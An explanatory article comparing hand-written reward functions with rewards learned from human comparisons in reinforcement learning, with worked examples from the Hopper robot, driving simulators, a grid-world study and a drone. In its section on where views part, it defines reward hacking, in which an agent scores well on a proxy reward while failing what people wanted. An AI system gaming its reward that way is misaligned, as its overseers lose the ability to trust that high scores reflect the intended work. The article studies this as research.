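# Hand-written versus learned criteria for good behaviour in reinforcement learning from human feedback

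## How a control agent is told what counts as good behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control simulated robots, drive cars and time traffic lights. Someone has to decide what earns the reward. A designer can write the rule as a formula, or people can judge which samples of the agent's behaviour are better, and a second program can learn a reward from their judgements. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most people have encountered its results in chatbots, but its best-known early demonstration used simulated robots and video games.

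In practice, written criteria appear in both approaches, because whoever hires the raters usually gives them written instructions. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes these instructions as intricate documents with corner cases and priorities. Much of the dispute is about where people should write the criteria and how much a model should infer.

### The Hopper and its reward

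The Hopper, a standard practice problem, contains all the parts. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains a widely used library of such problems, documents the current version on its *Hopper* page. The robot is a flat, one-legged figure with three hinges joining its torso, thigh, leg and foot. Its task is to hop to the right.

The agent is the control program. Every 0.008 seconds it receives the state, here 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. It then issues an action, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at each joint. The policy is the mapping from states to actions, nowadays usually a neural network. It can be either deterministic or a set of probabilities over actions (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). Everything outside the agent is the environment,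 including the body and the simulated physics that produces the next state.

After each action the agent also receives a reward, a single number. The rule that produces the number is the reward function, and for the Hopper someone has written it by hand:

reward = 1 if the robot is "healthy" + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × the sum of the squared torques

The robot is "healthy", roughly, when its torso is more than 0.7 metres above the ground and tilts by less than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The episode ends if the robot becomes unhealthy. Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

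Under this formula, a Hopper that stands still receives about 1 per step, or about 1,000 over the episode. One that travels at 2 metres per second throughout receives nearly 3,000, and one that moves at 4 metres per second but falls after 100 steps receives about 500. The formula contains no penalty for falling, so a fall lowers the total only by cutting off all later reward. The designer has also decided that staying up for one step earns exactly as much as one metre per second of speed during that step.

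Training turns these numbers into behaviour. The policy starts out close to random and the robot falls almost at once. The training algorithm records the states, actions and rewards, adjusts the policy so that action sequences with high totals become more likely, and repeats the cycle many times over. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes the goal as choosing the policy π that maximises the expected sum of rewards:

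V(π) = E( R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) )

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and E is the average over randomness in the policy and the environment. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Because the agent is trained to maximize the sum of rewards, it can learn to crouch, which earns little, in order to leap, which earns more. It has to discover this by trying actions whose value it does not yet know and working out which of many earlier actions led to a later reward. The formula is the only information about the designer's wishes that the process uses, so if the designer wants a graceful landing but the formula leaves it out, training does not reward one.

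### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A short formula can describe good hopping fairly well, but other tasks are harder to specify. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe a household robot that arrives in a new home and has to learn where its owners want things stowed and which habits annoy them. They argue that in many real problems of this kind, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself. The owners may still be able to recognise good behaviour when they see it.

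In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents using human comparisons of short clips. A rater watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or reports being unable to tell. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a number to what the agent observed and did at each step. Three processes run in parallel: the agent practises with the reward model's output as its reward, the system selects pairs of clips from that practice and sends them to raters, and the reward model is refitted to all the comparisons so far. The agent's target therefore shifts as the judgements come in.

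A comparison is not a number, so the fitting needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Add up the reward model's output over clip A and call the total R(A), and do the same for clip B. The model then puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

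Suppose the totals are 3 and 1. Then exp 3 is about 20.1, exp 1 is about 2.7, and the probability is 20.1 / 22.8, or about 0.88. Totals of 103 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins. For the same reason, comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward, and the team rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on it.

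Fitting means adjusting the network until its predicted probabilities agree with the raters' answers as well as they can. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, which adds up over all comparisons the quantity

−( μ(A) × log P(A over B) + μ(B) × log P(B over A) )

where μ(A) and μ(B) are the shares of the label that go to each clip. If the rater chose A, then μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. In the example above the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. Had the rater chosen B, it would be −log 0.12, or about 2.13, and the fitting procedure would push the two totals towards the opposite order.

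A tie gives half the label to each clip. With totals of 3 and 1, the loss is about 1.13, and it reaches its minimum of 0.69 only when the totals are equal, so a tie pulls the two clips' rewards together. "Can't tell" has no effect because the comparison never enters the data. A rater who sees two equally bad clips can therefore teach the model that they are equally bad only by choosing "tie". Not every project lets raters choose a tie. Lambert describes a five-point scale for comparing chatbot answers, with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early language-model work that forces raters to pick a side.

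People also press the wrong key. With the formula alone, one mistake on a pair whose totals differ by 10 would add a loss of about 10, enough to distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This assumption lowers the 0.88 in the example to about 0.84 and caps the loss from any one mistake at about 3.

### Three places to write the criteria

The reward function is the obvious place to define good behaviour, and the Hopper's designer defined it there. A person can also put the criteria in a program that labels comparisons or in the instructions for human raters.

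The simplest labelling program is a scripted teacher, also known as a synthetic oracle. It uses a known reward function to add up the reward in each clip, then picks the clip with the higher total. Researchers use it to test learning methods quickly and against a known right answer. Because a flawless teacher is easy to learn from, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks, includes teachers that imitate human failings. One gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, one puts more weight on the end of the clip, one declares a tie when the totals are close, and one skips pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour. The two learning methods tested worked well with ties and skips but often did badly with wrong answers. On a hard task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs were even more useful than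 the one that always chose correctly.

A labelling program can also work without an overall reward formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) had an expert rank the things worth measuring. For traffic lights, queue length might come first and average wait second. Their program compares two clips on the top item and moves down the list only if the clips are close. The labels then train a Bradley-Terry reward model, just as human labels would. The researchers drop any pair that the list cannot separate, because they found that ties made almost no difference to training.

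Instructions to raters can set the same kind of criteria in ordinary words. Christiano and colleagues told the people judging Hopper clips to put movement to the right first and to use the height of the robot's centre as a tiebreaker. The standard reward, by contrast, gives no credit for height once the robot is above the 0.7-metre minimum, as the weights in Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper* show. This variant reports forward speed, height and control cost as separate rewards, and recovers the standard task with weights of 1, 0 and 0.001.

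Three terms describe how such criteria fit together. In a lexicographic order, a lower criterion counts only when all the higher ones tie. The tie margin is the largest difference on a criterion that still counts as a tie. Suppose one Hopper clip covers 1.05 metres and another covers 1.00 metre with a higher hop. With a margin of 10 centimetres the higher hop wins, and with a margin of 1 centimetre the longer distance does. Bukharin and colleagues set the margin for each criterion to its standard deviation in the data, whereas the Hopper raters read only "roughly tied" and had to judge what that meant. An asymmetric priority makes a failure count for more than a success of similar size. Raters of Space Invaders clips read that shooting enemy ships was good and that getting shot was "very bad", but were given no figure for how much worse.

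### Where the views part

All of these methods give the agent one number per step, and people disagree about what such a number can express. The "reward hypothesis", which Murphy traces to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that reward functions of the usual kind, which depend only on the current state and action, cannot reproduce every possible ranking of behaviours. It is also hard to express priorities in which a minor criterion should only break ties, because in a weighted sum enough of the minor criterion can outweigh the major one.

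Raters may also not follow the criteria they read. Human and scripted labels do sometimes differ. In a maze task in *Preference Transformer* (2023), the human rater noticed which way the robot was heading and labelled the pair correctly, while the scripted teacher got it wrong. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) warns against treating the two kinds of label as interchangeable. But such a disagreement does not by itself show whether the rater strayed from the criteria or the criteria missed something that the rater saw.

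A proxy reward is a reward function that stands in for what its designer really wants. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward in use but fails to do what people wanted. An incomplete proxy does not always make this possible. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, it can never score higher by doing something the owner likes less, even though the reward still omits the kitchen.

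*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that covers both hand-written and learned rewards. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some ordinary starting policy. Hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than that starting policy achieved. By this definition, both kinds of reward can look sound before training and fail during it. Which kind fails sooner and which is easier to repair are still open questions.

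The last disagreement is over who or what should apply the written criteria. Human raters can use judgement in cases the criteria don't cover, but they are slow and expensive. A program is cheap and consistent, but every criterion must be expressed as a measurable quantity. A language model can read the same instructions as a person, and Lambert reports that many newcomers to RLHF already use AI feedback or ready-made reward models to avoid collecting human data from scratch.

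## The case for writing the reward by hand

People who favour hand-written rewards argue that anyone can read the formula, and that a designer can calculate the reward for a given behaviour before training starts. Correcting a fault may take one edited line, and the same formula can be reused for another robot or training algorithm. It also needs no human ratings. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe large sets of ratings as often prohibitively expensive. They add that for many tasks a person can readily write a reward that reflects the aim, even if an agent may find ways to exploit it.

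There is also a safety argument for writing the reward by hand. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one, and consider it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly in cars. Nobody has the right reward to compare a written one with either, but a person can at least inspect a written reward term by term.

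### Weights as exchange rates

Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums, and the weights set the rate at which the agent can trade one criterion for another. In the standard Hopper reward, the forward term is speed and each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so one metre of travel adds 125 points at any speed. Staying up adds 1 point per step, the same as 8 millimetres of travel. The effort penalty, which has a weight of 0.001, is much smaller. Running all three joints at full torque subtracts 0.003 points per step, or 3 points over the full eight seconds, the same as the reward for 2.4 centimetres of travel. A designer who wanted the robot to save energy could see from these figures, without training anything, that the penalty will hardly discourage waste.

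The same arithmetic gives the reward lost in a fall. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second earns about 3 points per step, so it loses about 1,500 points if it falls halfway through the episode, equivalent to 12 metres of travel. It loses about 30 points if it falls ten steps before the end.

The Hopper's history also shows how people repair a written reward. The code used to give the robot the staying-up bonus on every step, even when it was "unhealthy". This hardly mattered when a fall ended the episode, but if someone switched that rule off, a fallen robot got the same bonus as a standing one. Farama Foundation fixed the bug in version 5. An older Farama Foundation page also gave the forward term as the position before the action minus the position after it, which would reward hopping to the left. The current page gives the correct order.

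Choosing the rates is harder than reading them. In Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the maintainers recommend starting with an effort weight of 0 and increasing it as needed, which amounts to trial and error. More criteria make this worse. Bukharin and colleagues give an example from traffic lights with six:

reward = −0.5 × queue length − 0.5 × waiting time − 0.5 × delay − 0.25 × emergency stops − light changes + cars passing through

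Under the reward as written, one car getting through makes up for four emergency stops. Queues, waiting times and delays also tend to rise together, so the reward counts a traffic jam roughly three times, and changing one weight alters the effect of the others. Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding arbitrary weights by pricing everything in money. Some of these prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020.

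### The backflip formula

A written reward does not have to be a weighted sum. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, includes a hand-written reward for making the Hopper do a backflip:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Backroll is how fast the torso rotates backwards, in radians per second. Height is the torso's height in metres, and backslide is the robot's backward speed in metres per second. The code computes vel_act by multiplying the torque at each of the three joints by the joint's turning speed, then adding the results. It is positive when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving.

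With vel_act and backslide set to zero, the formula gives these rewards per step:

| What the robot is doing | Backroll | Height | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Jumping straight up | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Rotating backwards, low | 5 | 1.25 | 6.9 |
| Rotating backwards, high | 5 | 1.75 | 7.6 |
| Rotating forwards, high | −5 | 1.75 | −7.6 |

An extra half metre of height adds 0.75 to the reward during this backward rotation and nothing when the robot isn't rotating. No weighted sum of backroll and height can do this, because in a sum half a metre always adds half the height weight. Making height count for nothing without rotation would mean setting that weight to zero, and then height would count for nothing during a flip as well. Multiplying the two terms makes height count only when the robot is rotating.

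Designers can get round this limit by building any complications into the individual terms of the sum. Shi and Knox (2026) cite this standard argument in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, and they favour weighted sums partly because people can interpret them. For example, "backroll times height" could be a term in its own right. The sum would then express the condition, but only because the designer had thought of it and multiplied the two quantities beforehand.

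A designer can also find a gap by reading the formula. If the motors brake the joints hard enough, vel_act falls below about −14 and the bracket becomes negative. Rolling forwards then earns a positive reward, because both factors are negative. OpenAI's robot did learn to backflip, so it evidently did not settle on exploiting this, but a designer could close the gap in advance by not letting the bracket fall below zero.

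OpenAI's hand-written reward formula for the Hopper backflip has no term for landing. One full backward turn at a height of 1.25 metres adds about 1,080 points whether the robot comes down on its foot or its torso. A good landing raises the reward only if it helps the robot rotate again. OpenAI spent two hours writing the formula and judged the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than one learned from about 900 human comparisons. Anyone repeating the exercise with the current version of Hopper has to switch off the rule that ends the episode when the torso tilts too far.

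Some recent driving rewards use the same device. *CaRL* (2025) multiplies progress along the route by a series of penalty factors and ends the episode after a collision. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), the factors for lane position, speed and so on stay between 0.1 and 1. A car that gets 0.5 on two of them and 1 on the rest keeps a quarter of its credit for progress. Unlike in the backflip formula, the sign of that credit can't flip, however sloppy the driving.

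### Experts and a four-number reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how well people write rewards. They recruited 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, and gave each an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible.

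Participants wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. An easy correct answer was to give 1 when the agent wasn't hungry and 0 when it was, and every available algorithm could learn from that. Even so, 97% of participants used reward shaping, which means adding reward for behaviour that ought to lead to the goal, such as avoiding thirst. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against this in the standard textbook. They think the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, but not how.

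The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the intended behaviour, but only 47% did when the food and water were in opposite corners.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids, walking there earns 2.7, eating for about ten steps until thirst returns earns 10, and walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. The trip earns about 3.7 in 28 steps, while drinking earns up to 8.4 in the same time. The participant had ranked the four states sensibly but had not added up the rewards over time. In the recorded sessions, 83% of participants reasoned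 by ranking states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Booth and colleagues point out that the failures in the harder layouts fit the approach of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). That paper treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind, and has the robot avoid risks in new situations.

The study also casts doubt on reusing a hand-written reward, which may be overfitted, meaning that it works well with one training algorithm or group of settings and badly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence than the 53% figure, because participants competed for a bonus that depended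 on how their agent did with their own chosen algorithm, so they had little reason to care about the others.

A computer experiment in the same paper supports the same point without that complication. The team trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and each time ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, so a reward's rank at one discount factor barely predicted its rank at the other.

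Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem, and one hour is a short time to design a reward. But a reward for a real task would have more than four numbers to get wrong, and designing rewards by trial and error is common. In a separate survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and analysed ten of them in detail. Their main test compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Hardly anyone would choose the crash, but of the nine rewards they could test this way, seven gave the crash the higher total.

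The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this can happen. It gives 1 point per metre towards the destination and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It takes off 2 points for moving fully into another lane and 0.00002 for a total wreck, which is equivalent to losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A car that covers 500 metres, reaches 60 kilometres per hour, swerves fully into another lane and crashes therefore gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points, while a parked car gets 0.

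For the two rewards that put the trips in the right order, Knox and colleagues calculated how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better option. One is for crossing a junction. It takes off 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes 20 steps and totals 0.8, waiting until time runs out totals −1, and a crash halfway totals −10.1. If p is the chance of success, driving and waiting break even when

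0.8 × p − 10.1 × (1 − p) = −1

which gives a p of about 0.83. Driving therefore earns more than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six, or once every 110 metres. The other reward, the strictest of the nine, breaks even at about one crash per kilometre. By the team's rough estimate, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes 2,000 times less often than that. Under the seven rewards that failed the first test, driving beats parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

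These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. One of the seven failures was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also describes what a perfect learner would aim for, which may differ from how the trained cars drove. But for most of these rewards, the errors are so large that better assumptions would make little difference.

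Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. An untrained agent crashes often, so a heavy penalty can teach it not to move. In *DriveMind* (2025), agents trained on rewards that only punished mistakes ended up almost stationary. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a policy that can already drive, or with a small penalty that is raised to its proper level as the agent improves.

Low collision penalties are still in use. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, has a simple reward that gives 2.0 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.5 for a collision. If each trip has one goal and ends when the car collides, a car that crashes four times for every arrival scores the same as one that stays parked. The benchmark's more complex reward raises the collision penalty to 3.0. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among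 other reward terms, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also collect.

### Checking a reward before training

Defenders of written rewards can reply that people found these faults because the rewards were explicit. A designer can run the crash test with a formula and some arithmetic before training anything. It is one of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Others test for shaping, for missing criteria, and for criteria that count the same thing twice.

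The reply works only if the formula is available. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, just one fully described its reward, discount factor, time steps and rules for ending an episode. For the other nine, the team had to write to the authors. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also objects that in a domain as complex as driving, nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in some situation. It proposes automatic testing.

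Reading a reward may also help less than defenders of hand-written rewards assume. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of written rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task and asked which one in each pair better matched an expert's ranking of 12 sample episodes. Given only the formulas and the ranked episodes, the practitioners picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also had a score for how well each reward agreed with the ranking, they were right 93% of the time.

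The score is the number of pairs of episodes that the reward and the expert rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided (if there are no ties) by the total number of pairs. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one drive in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. The expert would probably reverse those two but agree with the reward on the other five pairs among these four cases. The score would then be (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67, which reveals the problem without any training.

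The study's conditions favoured the score. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, which also determined which answers were right, whereas a real expert would make mistakes and need time to produce the ranking. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a follow-up, notes that participants only had to choose between two finished rewards, and describes a study in which 11 practitioners set the weights on eight criteria from scratch. The results still support testing a written reward more than they support reading it. But the test relies on human judgements of behaviour, which writing the reward by hand was supposed to make unnecessary.

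Shi and Knox make such judgements part of writing the reward. The designer lists the objectives and keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". The designer then finds a measure for each objective, such as the price of the trip, and sets the weights by answering hypothetical "would you rather" questions. Someone who would pay $5 to arrive ten minutes earlier has ruled out every pair of weights that values ten minutes at less than $5. Each question is chosen to rule out roughly half of the remaining possibilities, so a reward with a few terms needs few answers.

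This method makes the trade-offs between measurements deliberate, but it makes no allowance for error, so one careless answer can permanently exclude the right weights. Christiano and colleagues built a 10% allowance for error into their reward model. The choice of measurements can also go wrong. In Shi and Knox's driving example, the measure for "minimise collisions" is peak acceleration or jerk, which would also penalise a car for braking hard to avoid a collision.

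## The case for learning the reward from human ratings

The main argument for learning a reward is that people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't define. A rater only has to watch the behaviour, without finding a measurement for everything that matters, as a designer writing a reward by hand must. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. Most people can tell whether an egg is scrambled, but it isn't clear how to express that as a function of a robot's sensor readings.

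Another way to avoid writing a formula is to show the robot what to do. A program can copy the demonstration, or work out a reward that would explain it. Neither method helps when nobody can give the demonstration. Few people could steer the Hopper's three motors through a backflip, though anyone can see whether it has done one. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) add that copying requires high-quality demonstrations, whereas people can compare two behaviours without being able to produce either.

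It would take people far too long to reward the agent directly at every step. An Atari agent in the 2017 experiments practised for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps per second. The raters saw about five hours of it, or 0.55%. The reward model supplies the reward for the play they don't see.

### Choosing which clips to show

Christiano and colleagues ran practice, rating and refitting in parallel, so the raters kept seeing clips of what the agent had recently learned to do. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent moving at random. After that, the team asked for comparisons at a rate proportional to

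2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of practice steps so far. The rate halves by 2 million steps and falls to a quarter by 6 million. This gives the reward model a reasonable start and saves some human effort for behaviour that appears only later.

The team trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, and used the average of their rescaled outputs as the agent's reward. The system had many more clips than anyone could rate, so it used the three models to pick useful pairs. For each pair it sent to a rater, it drew about ten candidates and kept the one on which the models' predictions varied most.

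If the three models put the chance that a rater prefers clip A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.11, and at least one prediction will be badly wrong whichever clip the rater chooses. If all three models predict 0.5, the variance is zero. The average prediction is the same, but it may be 0.5 because the clips are equally good, in which case the rater's answer would add little information. Christiano and colleagues call their method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

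### Results on robots and games

To test whether ratings alone could teach a task, the researchers had to remove other clues. For example, a rule that ends the episode when the Hopper falls reveals that falling matters. They replaced such rules with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, and on the Atari games they blacked out the score. They also dropped the robots' penalty for using large torques, because a rater can't see torque in a video. Ratings are limited in this respect, since a person watching clips can't penalize effort by an exact amount as the written Hopper reward can.

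On eight simulated robot tasks, the team trained agents on 700 human comparisons, on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, or directly on the true reward. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched direct training on every task, although their progress was less steady. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones (700 had about the same effect as 350 scripted ones) to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better.

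With 1,400 scripted comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, even though the scripted teacher's answers came from that same reward. The team tentatively suggests that a reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. A Hopper might then earn reward for a good crouch as well as for the leap that follows, which makes the leap easier to discover.

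The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 scripted comparisons matched or came close to training on the game's score. Scripted comparisons took longer to reach that level on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout, though the agents still improved a great deal. The human raters made 5,500 comparisons per game, which often worked about as well as 40% fewer scripted ones. The agent trained on human ratings never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, however, training on human ratings worked better than training on the score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

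Every result with human raters comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games, so a gap between human and scripted ratings on any one task could be luck. One of the researchers also did the rating for two of the eight robot tasks. The finding that agents can learn from human ratings is more secure, because they did so on most of the fifteen tasks.

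The experiments were also cheap. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

### The learned backflip

These tasks all had a known reward, which the researchers needed to measure success. The method is more useful when no reward is known. According to OpenAI, a rater spent less than an hour on the 900 or so comparisons behind the Hopper's backflip, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI's written formula left out the landing, but a rater who sees a bad landing can prefer the other clip without having thought about landings beforehand.

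The team taught two more new behaviours using the same method and settings. A two-legged robot called the Half-Cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars, which is the opposite of what the score rewards. It did so for much of the episode but faltered when the background changed.

The backflip shows that an hour of rating can be enough to teach a behaviour that is awkward to write down. It is weaker evidence that learning a reward from ratings works better than writing one by hand. The researchers themselves rated the clips for all three new behaviours, and OpenAI also judged the learned flip to be more elegant. The comparison covers only one published formula and one published learned flip, and a few more hours of work might have improved the formula. The hour of rating also excludes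 the time spent building the rating system, although the team could reuse that system for later tasks.

### Why compare clips instead of scoring them

A rater could give each clip a mark out of ten instead of choosing between two clips. Christiano and colleagues tested scoring with a scripted teacher that reported the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to these scores, although a score would seem to carry more information than a comparison.

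The likely reason is that the robots' rewards vary widely in size. Suppose two early clips have totals of 1 and 3, and two later ones have totals of 200 and 260. The usual way to fit scores is to minimise the squared error. A model that predicts 2 for both early clips has a total squared error of 2, while one that predicts 230 for both later clips has an error of 1,800, so the fit depends almost entirely on the later pair. With comparisons, a model that gives both clips in a pair the same score has a loss of 0.69 on either pair, so both pairs count equally. On the Atari games, the researchers had already reduced every reward to roughly its sign, which removes the problem, and neither method was consistently better.

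Because a program supplied perfect scores, this experiment tested the fitting and not the raters. The team found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite psychological research that supports this. Someone who gives scores has to keep a scale in mind, and the scale can drift during the session.

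Comparisons take longer than single labels, but they can still be the better use of a rater's time. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measured feedback in minutes rather than number of questions. After 20 minutes, all the methods that used comparisons performed considerably better than one that used sparse labels. However, comparisons alone did not clearly make the agents safer. The only method that did clearly better on the study's safety measure after 40 minutes also asked people to justify their choices.

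The length of the clips matters too. Christiano and colleagues found that they would need significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames than from clips. The model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew in proportion to clip length, so the team used the shortest clips in that range.

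### From a simulated walker to a real drone

*PEBBLE* (2021) reduced the number of comparisons needed with two changes. Before anyone rates anything, the agent practises reaching unfamiliar states, so the first clips show a range of behaviour and not just falls. The program also keeps the agent's old experience and recalculates the rewards for it whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can go on learning from it. With these changes, the Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons.

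The paper also compared human feedback with a hand-written reward. Under the written reward, a simulated two-legged robot called the Walker learned to move on one leg. When trained on 200 human comparisons instead, it walked on both legs. No one had to work out which term in the formula had favoured hopping, or how to define a natural walk. As in 2017, though, the researchers did the rating themselves.

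Merk and colleagues took the approach to a real drone weighing 220 grams. They wanted it to fly powerloops, which are repeated vertical circles, and first wrote a reward by hand:

reward = 0.5 × speed along the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − small penalties for jerky commands

The person who designed this formula then compared simulated clips, each 1.25 seconds long. Of the 1,064 comparisons, 1,000 produced usable answers and 64 were marked "can't tell". Rating and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew the loops on the real drone without further training.

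The designer and the formula often disagreed. The designer picked a winner in 924 of the 1,000 pairs, and the formula picked the same clip in 561 of those, or 60.7%. Random choice would have matched the designer about 50% of the time. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula did not capture qualities that matter to an observer, such as smoothness and timing.

That may be right, but other things could have lowered the figure. The formula never produces a tie, so it ranks one clip above the other even when the two are almost identical. It also penalises jerky commands, which the designer couldn't see directly in a video. And it is hard to say how much of the disagreement came from the formula without knowing how often the designer would give the same answer twice. The formula was also good enough to train a policy that flew the loops on the real drone.

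The team's second manoeuvre is better evidence for learning the reward. They trained the drone to fly a vertical figure of eight using only human comparisons and the same training settings. A hand-written reward would have required a new formula.

The raters don't have to be specialists. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one learning method on seven sets of simulated robot data, with human and scripted answers. Four people without a robotics background rated the clips for four of the sets. The method's average score was 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with scripted ones. The entire difference came from the two sets involving the Walker, and on the other five the method scored about the same with either kind of answer.

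### The cost of asking people

The most common objection to human ratings is that they cost too much. Ratings for one Atari game cost only $36, but a research project may involve dozens of tasks and several methods, with repeated runs of each. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences uses a scripted teacher for this reason. Much of the evidence for learning from people therefore comes from experiments that used simulated feedback.

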